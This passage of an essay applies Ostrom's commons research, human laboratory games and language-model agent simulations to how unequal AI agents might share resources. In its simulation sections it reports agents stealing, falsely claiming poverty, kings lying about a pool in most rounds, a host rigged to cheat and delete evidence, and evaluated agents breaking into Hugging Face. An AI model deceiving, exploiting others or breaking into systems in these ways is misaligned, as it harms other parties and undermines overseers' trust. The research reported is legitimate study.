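Nearly all these groups lived in states that recognised their rights or at least left them alone. Ostrom made this a condition of success in her seventh principle. At Alanya, the fishers deposited their agreement with the mayor and the local police, and cooperative officials cited a national law that gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements". The state's contribution was probably small, since the agreement wasn't legally binding and, according to SES Library, the authorities were unlikely to enforce it. But the police would presumably have intervened if a fisher had tried to take over the whole bay with armed men.

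States seem to matter most in disputes between groups. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico run their own canals but have long taken their disputes with each other to outside courts, and some still share water under agreements reached in court more than a century ago. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. Four people were shot in the conflict in 1999 before the national government began to mediate.

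The field studies are therefore good evidence that a sovereign doesn't have to write or enforce the detailed rules, but poor evidence that users could have kept the peace without one. The high seas would be a better test because no state governs them. However, the Mercatus Center notes that Ostrom developed many of her ideas in small, tight-knit communities, and that how far those ideas apply to the high seas is still an open question.

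### Users that copy themselves or act very fast

Ostrom's users were people, who can't duplicate themselves and who take time to empty a forest. AI agents may differ in both respects.

The lottery at Alanya gives each boat one lot. If one of 40 users could make 40 copies of itself, it would hold 41 of the 80 lots and win any majority vote on the rules. Graduated sanctions would also fail if it could commit every offence through a new copy with a clean record. The group could treat all copies as a single user, but it would need a reliable way to tell whose copies they were. Matching benefits to contributions should be less vulnerable to copying. If each farmer's share of water depends on his land and labour, two copies on one plot get no more than one farmer would.

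Monitoring is harder when agents can take a resource quickly. A fisher at Alanya catches an intruder because the intruder is still there when he arrives. If an agent can take 2% of what remains of a resource every hour, and someone checks once a day, 38% could be gone by the time of the check, and a mild penalty for a first offence would not deter the agent. Limiting how fast anyone can take the resource would work better, as a narrow gate does on a canal, provided that the fastest agent doesn't control the limit.

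Humans who share a resource with such agents could use other AI systems as monitors. They would need a way to check the monitors' work and replace any that did it badly, as the households in the Nepali forest could with their two guards.

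## Laboratory experiments with people

The fishers at Alanya could in principle have called the police. In a laboratory, an experimenter can rule out outside help and change one condition at a time, such as whether people may talk to each other. The subjects are usually students who play for small amounts of real money.

### Talk and fines in a shared pool

Hobbes thought that covenants without the sword were only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1992) tested this by giving some groups covenants alone, others swords alone, and others both. A covenant was an agreement that players reached in open discussion and nobody enforced. A sword was the chance to pay a fee to have another player fined. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) gives the main figures from this line of experiments.

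In each round, eight players each divided 10 tokens (25 in some sessions) between a shared pool and a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token. If the pool held *X* tokens, each token in it paid 23 − *X*/4 cents, so every extra token lowered the return on all the others. The group earns most with 36 tokens in the pool, when each pays 14 cents. But selfish players put in more, because most of the loss falls on the other seven. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, so the pool holds 64 and each token in it pays 7 cents. The group then gains only about 40% as much over the safe investment as it could have.

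Without talk or fines, players with 10 tokens got 37% of that gain, close to the prediction. Players with 25 tokens got −3%, which is slightly worse than if they had ignored the pool, and worse than perfectly selfish and rational players would have done. Many subjects followed a rule of thumb, putting in more after the pool had paid over 5 cents and less after it had paid under 5, so returns kept rising and falling.

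In other sessions, the players discussed what to do face to face before each round, then made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. Standard theory predicts that the discussion won't help. The game has to end, and a player who cheats in the last round has no future cooperation to lose. If everyone will cheat in the last round anyway, nobody loses anything by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning works back to the first round.

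Once they could talk, groups whose players had 10 tokens each got close to 100% of the possible gain, and players broke their agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5%. When players had 25 tokens each, groups got 62% of the possible gain and players broke the agreement 13% of the time. Cheating is more tempting with more tokens. If everyone else keeps to the best agreement, a player with 10 tokens can nearly double their gain from the pool by cheating, and a player with 25 can multiply it by two and a half.

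The players couldn't tell who had cheated, so they scolded the cheat without naming anyone. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks alone often made the cheat stop.

In the sessions with fines, players had 25 tokens and could see what each other player had invested. They could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. A selfish player would never do this in a game that is sure to end, because he would pay the whole fee himself but share any benefit with the group. The subjects did it often, and more so when fines cost less to impose or took more from the person fined. They mostly fined heavy investors, but some who had been fined retaliated against light investors, whom they suspected of having fined them.

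| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of the largest possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fine each other | 39% | No improvement from fining |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |

Fines worked much better after a discussion. Hadfield and Weingast's model of boycotts may explain why. In the model, many people can punish the same conduct only if they have agreed on what counts as wrong. Without an agreement, a player who was fined could see the fine as a penalty for greed or as a personal attack. However, the figures don't show how much fines added to the effect of talking, because the groups that only talked did so before every round, while those that also used fines talked only once.

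Ostrom and her colleagues also invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines, and how large. Four of six groups adopted an agreement with fines. They got 93% of the possible gain, and players broke the agreement 4% of the time. The other two groups got 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. The result is consistent with Ostrom's design principles, which recommend letting users write their own rules, but six groups are very few, and those that chose an agreement with fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

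Later work has found less support for fines than for talk. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, note that fines had raised cooperation in simpler games, where each unit a player contributes brings the same benefit however much the group has already contributed. In their experiment the benefit varied, as it does in a real fishery. Fines improved neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could talk, while talk worked well without fines. A news report, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), describes a similar finding from an experiment by Ostrom and colleagues in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens.

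The effect of fines also depends on who uses them. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* discusses a 2008 comparison by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat and some other cities, students often punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves, and cooperation suffered.

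### Theft and trade

*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) examines goods held by individuals, whereas the pool in the experiments above belonged to nobody. Subjects produced goods and could gain by specialising and trading, but they could also take each other's goods at no loss to themselves. Chapman University's *Steal or trade* (2010) describes a live demonstration in which students boldly took each other's things while bantering, pleading and scolding in a chat room.

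Only some groups came to respect property with nobody to enforce it. Those groups organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that Hume was right to call property a convention.

In some sessions the experimenters also offered the players private means of protection, which made things worse on average. This fits poorly with the idea, supported by the hawk-dove game, that owners are safest when they can defend themselves. Defence may be a poor substitute for an agreement that the players might otherwise have made.

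Kimbrough then tried to predict such behaviour with simple software agents. He set them up to match what people did when the experimenter protected property, then used them to forecast what people would do without that protection. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* reports that the forecast failed because the subjects invented a convention the software agents lacked. In 5 of 6 sessions they settled on "mutual taking", in which two people let each other take what they need, turning theft into a form of trade. When Kimbrough gave the software agents this convention as an option, they adopted it and again behaved like the people.

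A period without property protection can hinder later trade. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson had players in three villages build up trade in a good that was available only abroad. Players whose property had been unprotected earlier in the experiment found it harder to form the personal ties this trade required. Groups that fail to establish property rights may therefore lose some of the trade that would have given them a reason to respect those rights.

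People can also learn to give instead of take. *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which players could hand over resources, try to take them, or resist, and resistance hurt both sides. Their good and bad periods came at different times, so a player with plenty could help one who was short and hope for the same later. Many began by taking but gradually shifted to giving in turn, although the instructions had never suggested it. They faced much the same problem as Hume's two farmers and solved it without a formal promise.

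In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* (2008), the economists Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson studied a harsher setting, where people could live by theft as well as by production. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson used a similar choice to test Nozick's account of protection agencies. Each player had a supply of one commodity and could use it to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. In some sessions, players could also form groups and pool their resources. Allowing groups didn't increase cooperation, and it may have made conflict worse. A group large enough to protect its members is also better equipped to rob outsiders, which is what Cowen feared from a network of agencies.

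### Whether the rich get richer by fighting

In the simple version of Hirshleifer's model described earlier, both sides always spent the same fraction of their resources on fighting. He also worked out what happens if each side chooses its own fraction. Suppose A has 80 units of resources and B has 20. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, everything they produce goes into a common pot, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it.

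If decisiveness (*m*) is 1, B does best to put all 20 of its resources into fighting, because a bigger share of what A produces is worth more to B than anything B could produce itself. A puts about 25 into fighting and gets only 55% of the pot, although it started with 80% of the resources. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. If *m* is 4, A puts in about 31 and gets 85%, which is more than its starting share. In both cases, about half of the resources go into fighting.

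Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested these predictions with human subjects in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998). The results broadly agreed with the model. The poorer side gained ground when decisiveness was low, and the richer side came out ahead when it was high.

That is encouraging for agents that are merely poorer, but A's only advantage in this example is that it has more resources. If each unit of A's fighting effort also counts for ten of B's, A needs to put only about 11 units into fighting when *m* is 1, and it gets 84% of the pot. The paradox of power then disappears, even though B still puts everything it has into fighting.

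### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) is the most direct test of very unequal power. In the experiment, 280 students played a single round in groups of four. A double-blind payment procedure kept their choices private even from the experimenters.

In one version, the group starts with a pool worth $120. Each of the four players can take up to $30 from it but keeps only $1 of every $3 taken, and the rest is lost. The players then split whatever remains equally. The group ends up with $120 if nobody takes anything and $40 if everyone takes the maximum. A player who takes $3 gains $1 and loses 75 cents from his share of the pool, so a selfish player takes as much as he can.

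Cox and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, all four players choose at once. In the second, a "boss" sees what the other three have taken before choosing, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also moves last but may take everything that is left.

Equal players did much better than the $40 predicted for selfish players. Groups with a boss did not do significantly worse than equal groups in this version, so moving last mattered little by itself. Groups with a king did much worse. The three "peasants" took about $17 each and left about $70 in the pool, of which the king took about $48.

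| Pool game with a king | If everyone takes all they can | What players did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Left by the peasants | $30 | $70 |
| Taken by the king | $30 | $48 |
| Each peasant's earnings | $10 | $11 |
| King's earnings | $10 | $21.60 |

The peasants' restraint earned them about a dollar each and more than doubled the king's income. The $22 the king left in the pool overstates his own restraint. Taking it would have gained him less than $2, because he was going to get a quarter of it anyway.

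The weak players' generosity did not clearly lead to better treatment either. Across all 53 bosses and kings, the amount the first three players had given or left made no significant difference to what the last player did. With so few last movers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The other version starts with private property. Each player has $10 and can put any of it into a common fund, where it triples in value before the four split it equally. A king may take from the fund. Cox and colleagues designed the two versions so that equivalent choices led to the same payoffs. The peasants were slightly more generous in this version than in the pool game, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The kings took only $0.63 on average, after subtracting anything they added.

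Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. Everything in the fund is there because the peasants gave it, so a king may feel that he owes them something. In the pool game, the king sees that the peasants have taken money. This suggests that people treat wealth differently when it began as somebody's own. However, the king could never touch the dollars that a peasant kept out of the fund, so the experiment doesn't show whether he would have left them alone.

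There were only 19 kings in each version. Cox and colleagues had doubled the original samples after seeing a striking difference, to make sure that it wasn't an accident. That was a sensible precaution, but adding subjects after looking at the results makes the usual significance tests less reliable. (Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, has since adapted the pool game for language models.)

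### Strong players who face resistance or rivals

Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace studied unequal power to punish in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010). Their subjects contributed to a common fund and could then punish each other, but some players' punishments did more damage than others'. When the average strength of punishment was the same, the unequal groups cooperated as well as the equal ones. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak, punished more, and earned more.

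So cooperation can survive some inequality in the power to punish, although the strong benefit more. The weak players in this experiment could still hurt the strong, and everyone's contributions were useful to everyone else. The experiment is more like a canal with a mud dam, where farmers at the head end need help with repairs, than one with a permanent dam.

Where there are several strong players, the weak are also affected by how the strong treat each other. Wilson's *Competition or Collusion* describes an experiment in which elites can fight each other and demand tribute from peasants. When the elites had greater access to the peasants, they fought each other far more. When their access was limited, they extracted markedly more tribute. Icelandic farmers likewise lost their bargaining power when chieftains stopped competing for them. But competition also had a drawback in the experiment,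 because the elites competed through violence rather than by offering the peasants better terms.

### What people bring into the laboratory

In most of these experiments, people acted less selfishly than the simplest models predict. They kept unenforceable promises in games that were sure to end, paid to punish cheats, and left money in a pool when they could have taken it. Their behaviour was closest to the prediction when they had 10 tokens each and couldn't talk.

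Ostrom attributes much of this to norms that people have absorbed. The players became indignant when someone broke a promise, and cheats tended to reform after being scolded. But being called a scumbucket by people who don't know who you are does you no financial harm, so an agent that felt no shame could carry on cheating. The same agent would have no reason to pay to fine anyone in the last round, so fines would fail too.

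Even the equal players in the double-blind pool game showed restraint, so fear of being judged can't be the whole explanation. Habit may account for some of the restraint. People spend most of their lives among others they will meet again, and keeping promises usually benefits them there. A student may follow the same rule with strangers for an hour without working out whether it helps in this game. An AI agent might have picked up such habits from its training, or it might notice that the game is about to end.

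Software without feelings can reproduce some of what people do. Ostrom describes a 1997 study by Peter Deadman, who programmed agents with rules of thumb like those her subjects used. The agents overused the pool much as the subjects did, with the same rise and fall in returns, but this match covers only the sessions in which subjects did not talk. Kimbrough's agents adopted mutual taking, which suggests that following a convention depends less on human nature than inventing one does. Both sets of agents were very simple, and a more capable agent might work out such a convention for itself.

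The stakes were also tiny. A player who would give up at most $5 to keep her word will look trustworthy in an experiment where cheating earns her $1, but she will cheat when it earns her $1,000. Even in the pool experiments, players broke more agreements when they had more tokens to cheat with. Experiments with a few dollars at stake therefore can't show how people would behave when the stake is as valuable as a data centre.

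Short laboratory sessions may understate how well people cooperate, because a trader who expects years of business has more reason to be honest than a student who will go home in an hour. But short sessions also give a strong player little time to use its winnings to become stronger. The peasants could not starve, and the kings, who had one round each, could not use the $48 to take over the next group's pool.

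The experimenter is also a kind of sovereign, even in the sessions without an outside enforcer. When a player paid to have someone fined, the computer deducted the money, and the person fined couldn't refuse or fight back. Players who agreed on fines therefore had a reliable way to collect them. Agents with no authority above them would have to collect the fines themselves, and a much stronger agent could refuse to pay.

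## Simulations with AI agents

Researchers now run experiments like the ones above on *language models*, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can act by sending commands to software. A researcher describes a world in words, gives each agent a role and a list of allowed actions, and lets the agents play, sometimes for simulated weeks. These experiments do test AI agents, but whatever the agents win or lose exists only in the game.

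### Rules that nobody enforced

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and would die if it ran out of energy. The agents could talk, publish essays and vote on laws. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings, although the town's constitution forbade all three. The town had a police station, but reporting a crime there had no effect.

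Akkil and colleagues ran the town with each of four models, and with a mixture of all four.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within four days) | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% |
| Mixture | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model |

Each row describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran every version several times and report that the general character of each version stayed the same across runs, though the numbers varied.

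In the Claude world, agents left each other's holdings alone for 15 days with nobody to enforce the rule. This was an easy test, though, because they had little to gain by breaking it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined the published logs and found that crime gave the criminal nothing of value, so Grok's agents weren't attacking each other for profit either. The logs also suggest that agents died because they ran out of energy, not because of crime, which would explain how everyone in the GPT-5-mini world died with hardly any violence.

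Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world where an agent begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. The Grok world had only 4 such cases, but it lasted less than four days, and the rates per agent per day were about the same.

Most deals between agents failed. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds, and in one of those the seller returned the money. No bribe succeeded. Sometimes the promised payment never arrived, and sometimes the agent who was offered it voted the other way.

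In the mixed world, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Only 24 of the 237 were thefts. Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions there, and one Claude agent stole twice. Akkil and colleagues infer that agents drift towards the norms of those around them. That may be right, but Grok agents had only three of the ten roles in the mixed world, and a Gemini agent had the role of Anchor, whose profile calls for confrontation.

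### Blocking crimes or punishing them

The code behind Emergence World isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version and ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each. They used only one model, a version of Grok, because the Grok world had been so violent. After the first study, they also added rewards for crime. For example, intimidating another agent earned the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its wages.

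The three researchers had a stake in the result, since they were testing a protocol that two of them had designed, with rules that all three had helped develop. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

Under the protocol, every action is a signed entry in a shared record. Software can check an entry against the rules and refuse it before the action takes effect, or the action can go ahead and the record can serve as proof later. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared these approaches using five three-day runs of each.

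| Enforcement | Crimes in five runs |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Punishment, with uncertain proof from witnesses | 267 |
| Punishment, with certain proof from the record | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 |

Blocking was bound to work, because the software refused the only four commands that could commit a crime. Punishment was hardly tested, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and reported only about a tenth of them. In the next study, agents could report from anywhere, and the share rose to about a third. In that study, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and there were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it.

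Anchor, an agent whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in the first of these two studies and 86% in the second. It also received 54 of the 57 punishments in the second study. Offenders typically committed their next crime within an hour of being punished. The other agents may have responded to the record, since they committed 11 crimes with it and 28 without it.

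Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that an agent acts on its prompt and profile, so a punishment that leaves these unchanged may not change its behaviour. But their experiment didn't test a punishment large enough to deter a selfish offender. An offender lost 210 points for a proven report of intimidation. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the average loss was about 70 points, less than the 80 the offender gained. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations to make them unprofitable. Even then, Anchor might have carried on, since it treated being reported as more conflict.

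Agents who reported offenders also risked retaliation. In the second study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. Some people in the pool experiments similarly retaliated against players they suspected of fining them.

Blocking also did well in a market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), each trader makes one good at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit of the two goods it needs. The prompt tells traders that they owe each other nothing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

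### When the host cheats

In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues varied who ran the software that blocks crimes. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C. In some runs, C hosted the town and checked every action, and in others each organisation checked every action for itself.

They also programmed C to cheat in half the runs. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence from any log it controlled, and filed false reports against agents from A and B.

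| Who checks | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, honestly | 0 | None filed |
| C alone, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Every organisation, with C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host protected everyone as well as the shared record did. A cheating host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints. It didn't even protect its own side, because Anchor belonged to C and committed 39 of the 71 crimes against other agents from C.

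The shared record is a form of polycentric enforcement. An action takes effect only if every organisation except the actor's own approves it, so A can veto an attack on its agents even if B and C are working together. Convictions look less secure because they need the agreement of every organisation except the accused's, so B and C could apparently have agreed to punish A's agents for crimes that never happened. This is the problem of Weingast's ruler, who robs one group with the support of another. Any organisation could also have halted the town by refusing everyone else's actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested neither possibility.

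Agents from A and B didn't discipline the cheating host. They kept filing complaints, 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, although C never upheld one. They didn't fight back more than they had under an honest host, and nobody proposed expelling any of C's agents. Collective punishment depends on agents noticing that an arrangement has failed and withdrawing from it. These agents had only two days to do so, and they had been wrongly told in their instructions that the record would prove any crime they reported.

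The blocking also depended on software that controlled everything in the town and that no agent could attack. In the data centre case, agent A could cut B's cables without submitting an entry for approval.

### Sharing a fishery

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They tested 15 models in each setting, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and setting. Borah says most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't work out the long-term consequences of what they took.

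In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in the GovSim fishery write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round to survive. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

When the lake could supply 50 fish a round, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, where the supply fell to 28 fish, enough for only four agents, lawmaking raised the share from zero to 2.5%.

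The agents often proposed laws to exile a member but almost always voted them down if the ballot named the victim. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of the same exile law. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody. Most of those voting on the delayed law described the removal in their own words, so they had understood it. Timing mattered more than naming, because the law passed only 15% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named nobody.

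This is worrying for weak agents, because the others may easily pass a general rule that will ruin somebody later, even if a proposal to rob a particular owner today might alarm everyone. The land tax discussed earlier would be such a rule.

When Rehm gave the community a starting reserve of 100 units, the share of runs in the harshest lake that ended without starvation rose to 27.5%, and nearly all of these runs kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at length before acting raised the share to the same level, but every one of those successful runs involved removing members.

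More reasoning doesn't always help a group. In SanctSim, which David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built in 2025, agents contribute to a common fund and can join an institution that lets them punish each other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that reasoning models often stayed out of the institution and lived off others' contributions, as a selfish agent would, while some models without extended reasoning joined and cooperated.

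Agents that write their own rules may tend to leave out this kind of punishment. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote by discussion and vote with rules that an automated search found in advance. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed paying to punish each other, although one of their rules set a 5% penalty for contributing too little. Only one of the three settings, a game with a common fund, let players pay to punish. The search did find such a rule, an instruction to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum.

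The search's rules produced better results in that game. They also ended all conflict in a second setting, a grid where agents could rob and attack each other, partly through a rule against attacking first. But when Niranjani and colleagues changed the common fund so that contributions lost value, the rules still made agents contribute, and the groups that wrote their own rules did better.

### Kings and peasants from the same model

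In the "bosses and kings" experiment with people, groups did badly when one player could take everything the others left. Borah's simulation, SovSim, extends that game from one round to as many as twelve. As in the original, four agents share a $120 pool, and each earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 a round indefinitely. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

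As before, a boss moves last under the usual $30 limit, and a king moves last with no limit. In another version, the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is, and may lie. Borah ran each version five times per model, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
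| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, survival in these six models fell by 53% with a boss and by 77% with a king. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, it fell by 34.5% and 73%. Kings who could lie about the pool misreported it in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated it, which encourages peasants to take less and leave more for the king.

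However, a selfish king has little reason to destroy this pool. Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns $5 from that and $15 from his share of the remaining $60, and the pool returns to $120. If he takes all $75, he earns $25 now and nothing afterwards. He gains an extra $5 but loses $20 in every later round, so taking everything makes sense only in the last round.

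In the runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 behaved roughly like this selfish king, taking little until the last round and then a large share. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took about $73 in the first round, even though the model answered every question correctly in a separate test on how much an agent could sustainably take. Many of the collapses therefore look like mistakes, so they are poor evidence of how a strong agent that plans well would behave. Such an agent might keep the peasants going for as long as it profited from the pool.

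SovSim also varies the agents' rights but not their ability. The king and the peasants are copies of the same model, so the king is no better at planning. He is stronger only because the rules let him take more, and he can't learn to do without the pool.

In the first round, the kings played by four of the six models took much less than the roughly $48 that people took in the original experiment. Borah concludes that GPT-4o comes closest to human kings, comparing the $17.40 it took with a human figure of $18.16. But the $18.16 seems to count only what people took beyond $30, while the $17.40 counts everything GPT-4o took. The models also had a reason to take less, because they had eleven more rounds to play, whereas the people played only once.

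### Unequal fighters and unequal traders

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents different strengths and some food and land, and let them farm, trade or rob each other. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. In all four baseline runs they fought at first and ended up under a single ruler, which Dai and colleagues compare to Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature.

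The rules made a single ruler hard to avoid. An agent that gave in to a robber permanently became its subordinate and brought its own subordinates with it. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise, and eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler. Hobbes's subjects chose to set up a sovereign, but these agents could only choose whether to resist each robbery.

The differences in strength were also small. An agent one standard deviation above average had only about a 60% chance of beating an agent one standard deviation below. Dai and colleagues kept the range narrow so that no agent would dominate too early. That makes sense for a study of how order emerges, but it leaves out agents that almost always win.

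In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied unequal bargaining power with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, each need to cross a four-by-four board in six steps. To step on a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player who gets across scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing. On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can cross alone but Blue needs Red's help.

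Suppose Blue has to cross one red square. If the players don't cooperate, Red finishes with 70 points and Blue with 0. If Red pays for that square and gets nothing in return, Red has 65 and Blue has 75. If Blue pays for two of Red's steps in exchange, Red has 75 and Blue has 65, so both do better than they would without cooperating. But whoever pays first has to trust the other, as Hume's farmers do.

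In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's steps and then refuse. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the share of broken promises ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the unequal boards, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had ignored each other.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, and software turned the contract into code and enforced it. This raised Blue's average reward on the unequal boards by 68% and didn't significantly change Red's. Red could have demanded more, but about half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. Blue may have done well partly because Red didn't see how strong its own position was, and a more capable Red would probably demand better terms.

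Contracts in ordinary language worked less well than contracts in code. On boards where each player needed the other, both got across 79% of the time with a contract in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Players with a contract in ordinary language often assumed it covered everything they needed and stopped making other trades.

The contracts helped Blue, the weaker player, in a game where its chips were already safe. Red could refuse to trade but couldn't take Blue's chips, and the software gave a score of zero to any player who couldn't pay what a contract in code required. If Red could have taken the chips, it might not have needed a contract.

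### Role-play and real stakes

Agents in most of these simulations face copies of themselves, so the results can't show how a more capable model would treat a less capable one. The mixed town in Emergence World comes closest to testing this, but Akkil and colleagues chose four models from a similar price range and counted crimes by offender, not by victim. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also mention a real marketplace run by Anthropic, where people with stronger agents got better deals and those with weaker agents didn't notice, but nobody there could take anything by force.

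A few words can greatly change what an agent does in these games. In Rehm's harshest lake game, 91% of agents voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, but only 2.5% did after reading one about acting in their own interest. But when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, the two models tested behaved much the same, so they probably weren't just acting out stories about kings.

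A person who cares about her house won't give it up because of one sentence, so it is hard to believe that the agents in Rehm's lake valued their survival in anything like the way a person does. Their votes are weak evidence about agents with settled aims of their own, but better evidence about agents that do what their owners tell them. Companies also direct real agents with written instructions, and an agent told to provoke conflict might do so outside a game.

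Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied which instructions users would come to prefer for their agents. They told three models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for games about shared resources, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

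This is partly because, in one of the games, a player who contributes 1 unit to the common fund gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous and couldn't communicate, which ruled out reputation and boycotts. Willis and colleagues therefore show what competition between owners could do without those restraints, even if every model would follow public-spirited instructions.

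AI agents have also attacked real systems outside role-play. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the agents had met in a shared software cache and most of those active there joined the attack. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed some safeguards.

Such behaviour can change quickly from one model to the next. When Anthropic replayed a different incident, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model involved in the incident began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so at most 13% of the time. So the findings about Grok and GPT-4o may not hold for their successors.

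More capable agents could treat others better or worse. The economic models assume that agents know what they want and work out how to get it, but many of these agents didn't. Kings ruined pools that would have kept benefiting them, and Red missed deals that would have made it richer. A more capable king might leave the pool alone for longer, but a more capable Red might leave Blue with almost nothing.

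## Contracts enforced by code and agents that trade for real

In Wyse and colleagues' board game, software enforced the players' contracts. Programs on public blockchains do the same with real money. A *blockchain* is a ledger of who holds what, with identical copies kept on many computers. A *smart contract* is a program on the ledger that can hold assets and pay them out by a fixed rule. As Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents*, every computer in the network checks each step. Nobody, including the person who put the contract there, can change or stop it unless its code allows it.

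### An escrow between two agents

Suppose agent A wants to buy 50 tokens from agent B for 100 coins, and both the tokens and the coins exist only on the ledger. The agents could use a smart contract as an escrow.

1. A sends 100 coins to the contract, which holds them until Friday.
2. B checks the ledger and sees that the coins are there and that A can't take them back before Friday.
3. If B sends the 50 tokens in time, the contract passes the tokens to A and the coins to B in a single step.
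4. If B doesn't, the contract returns the coins to A.

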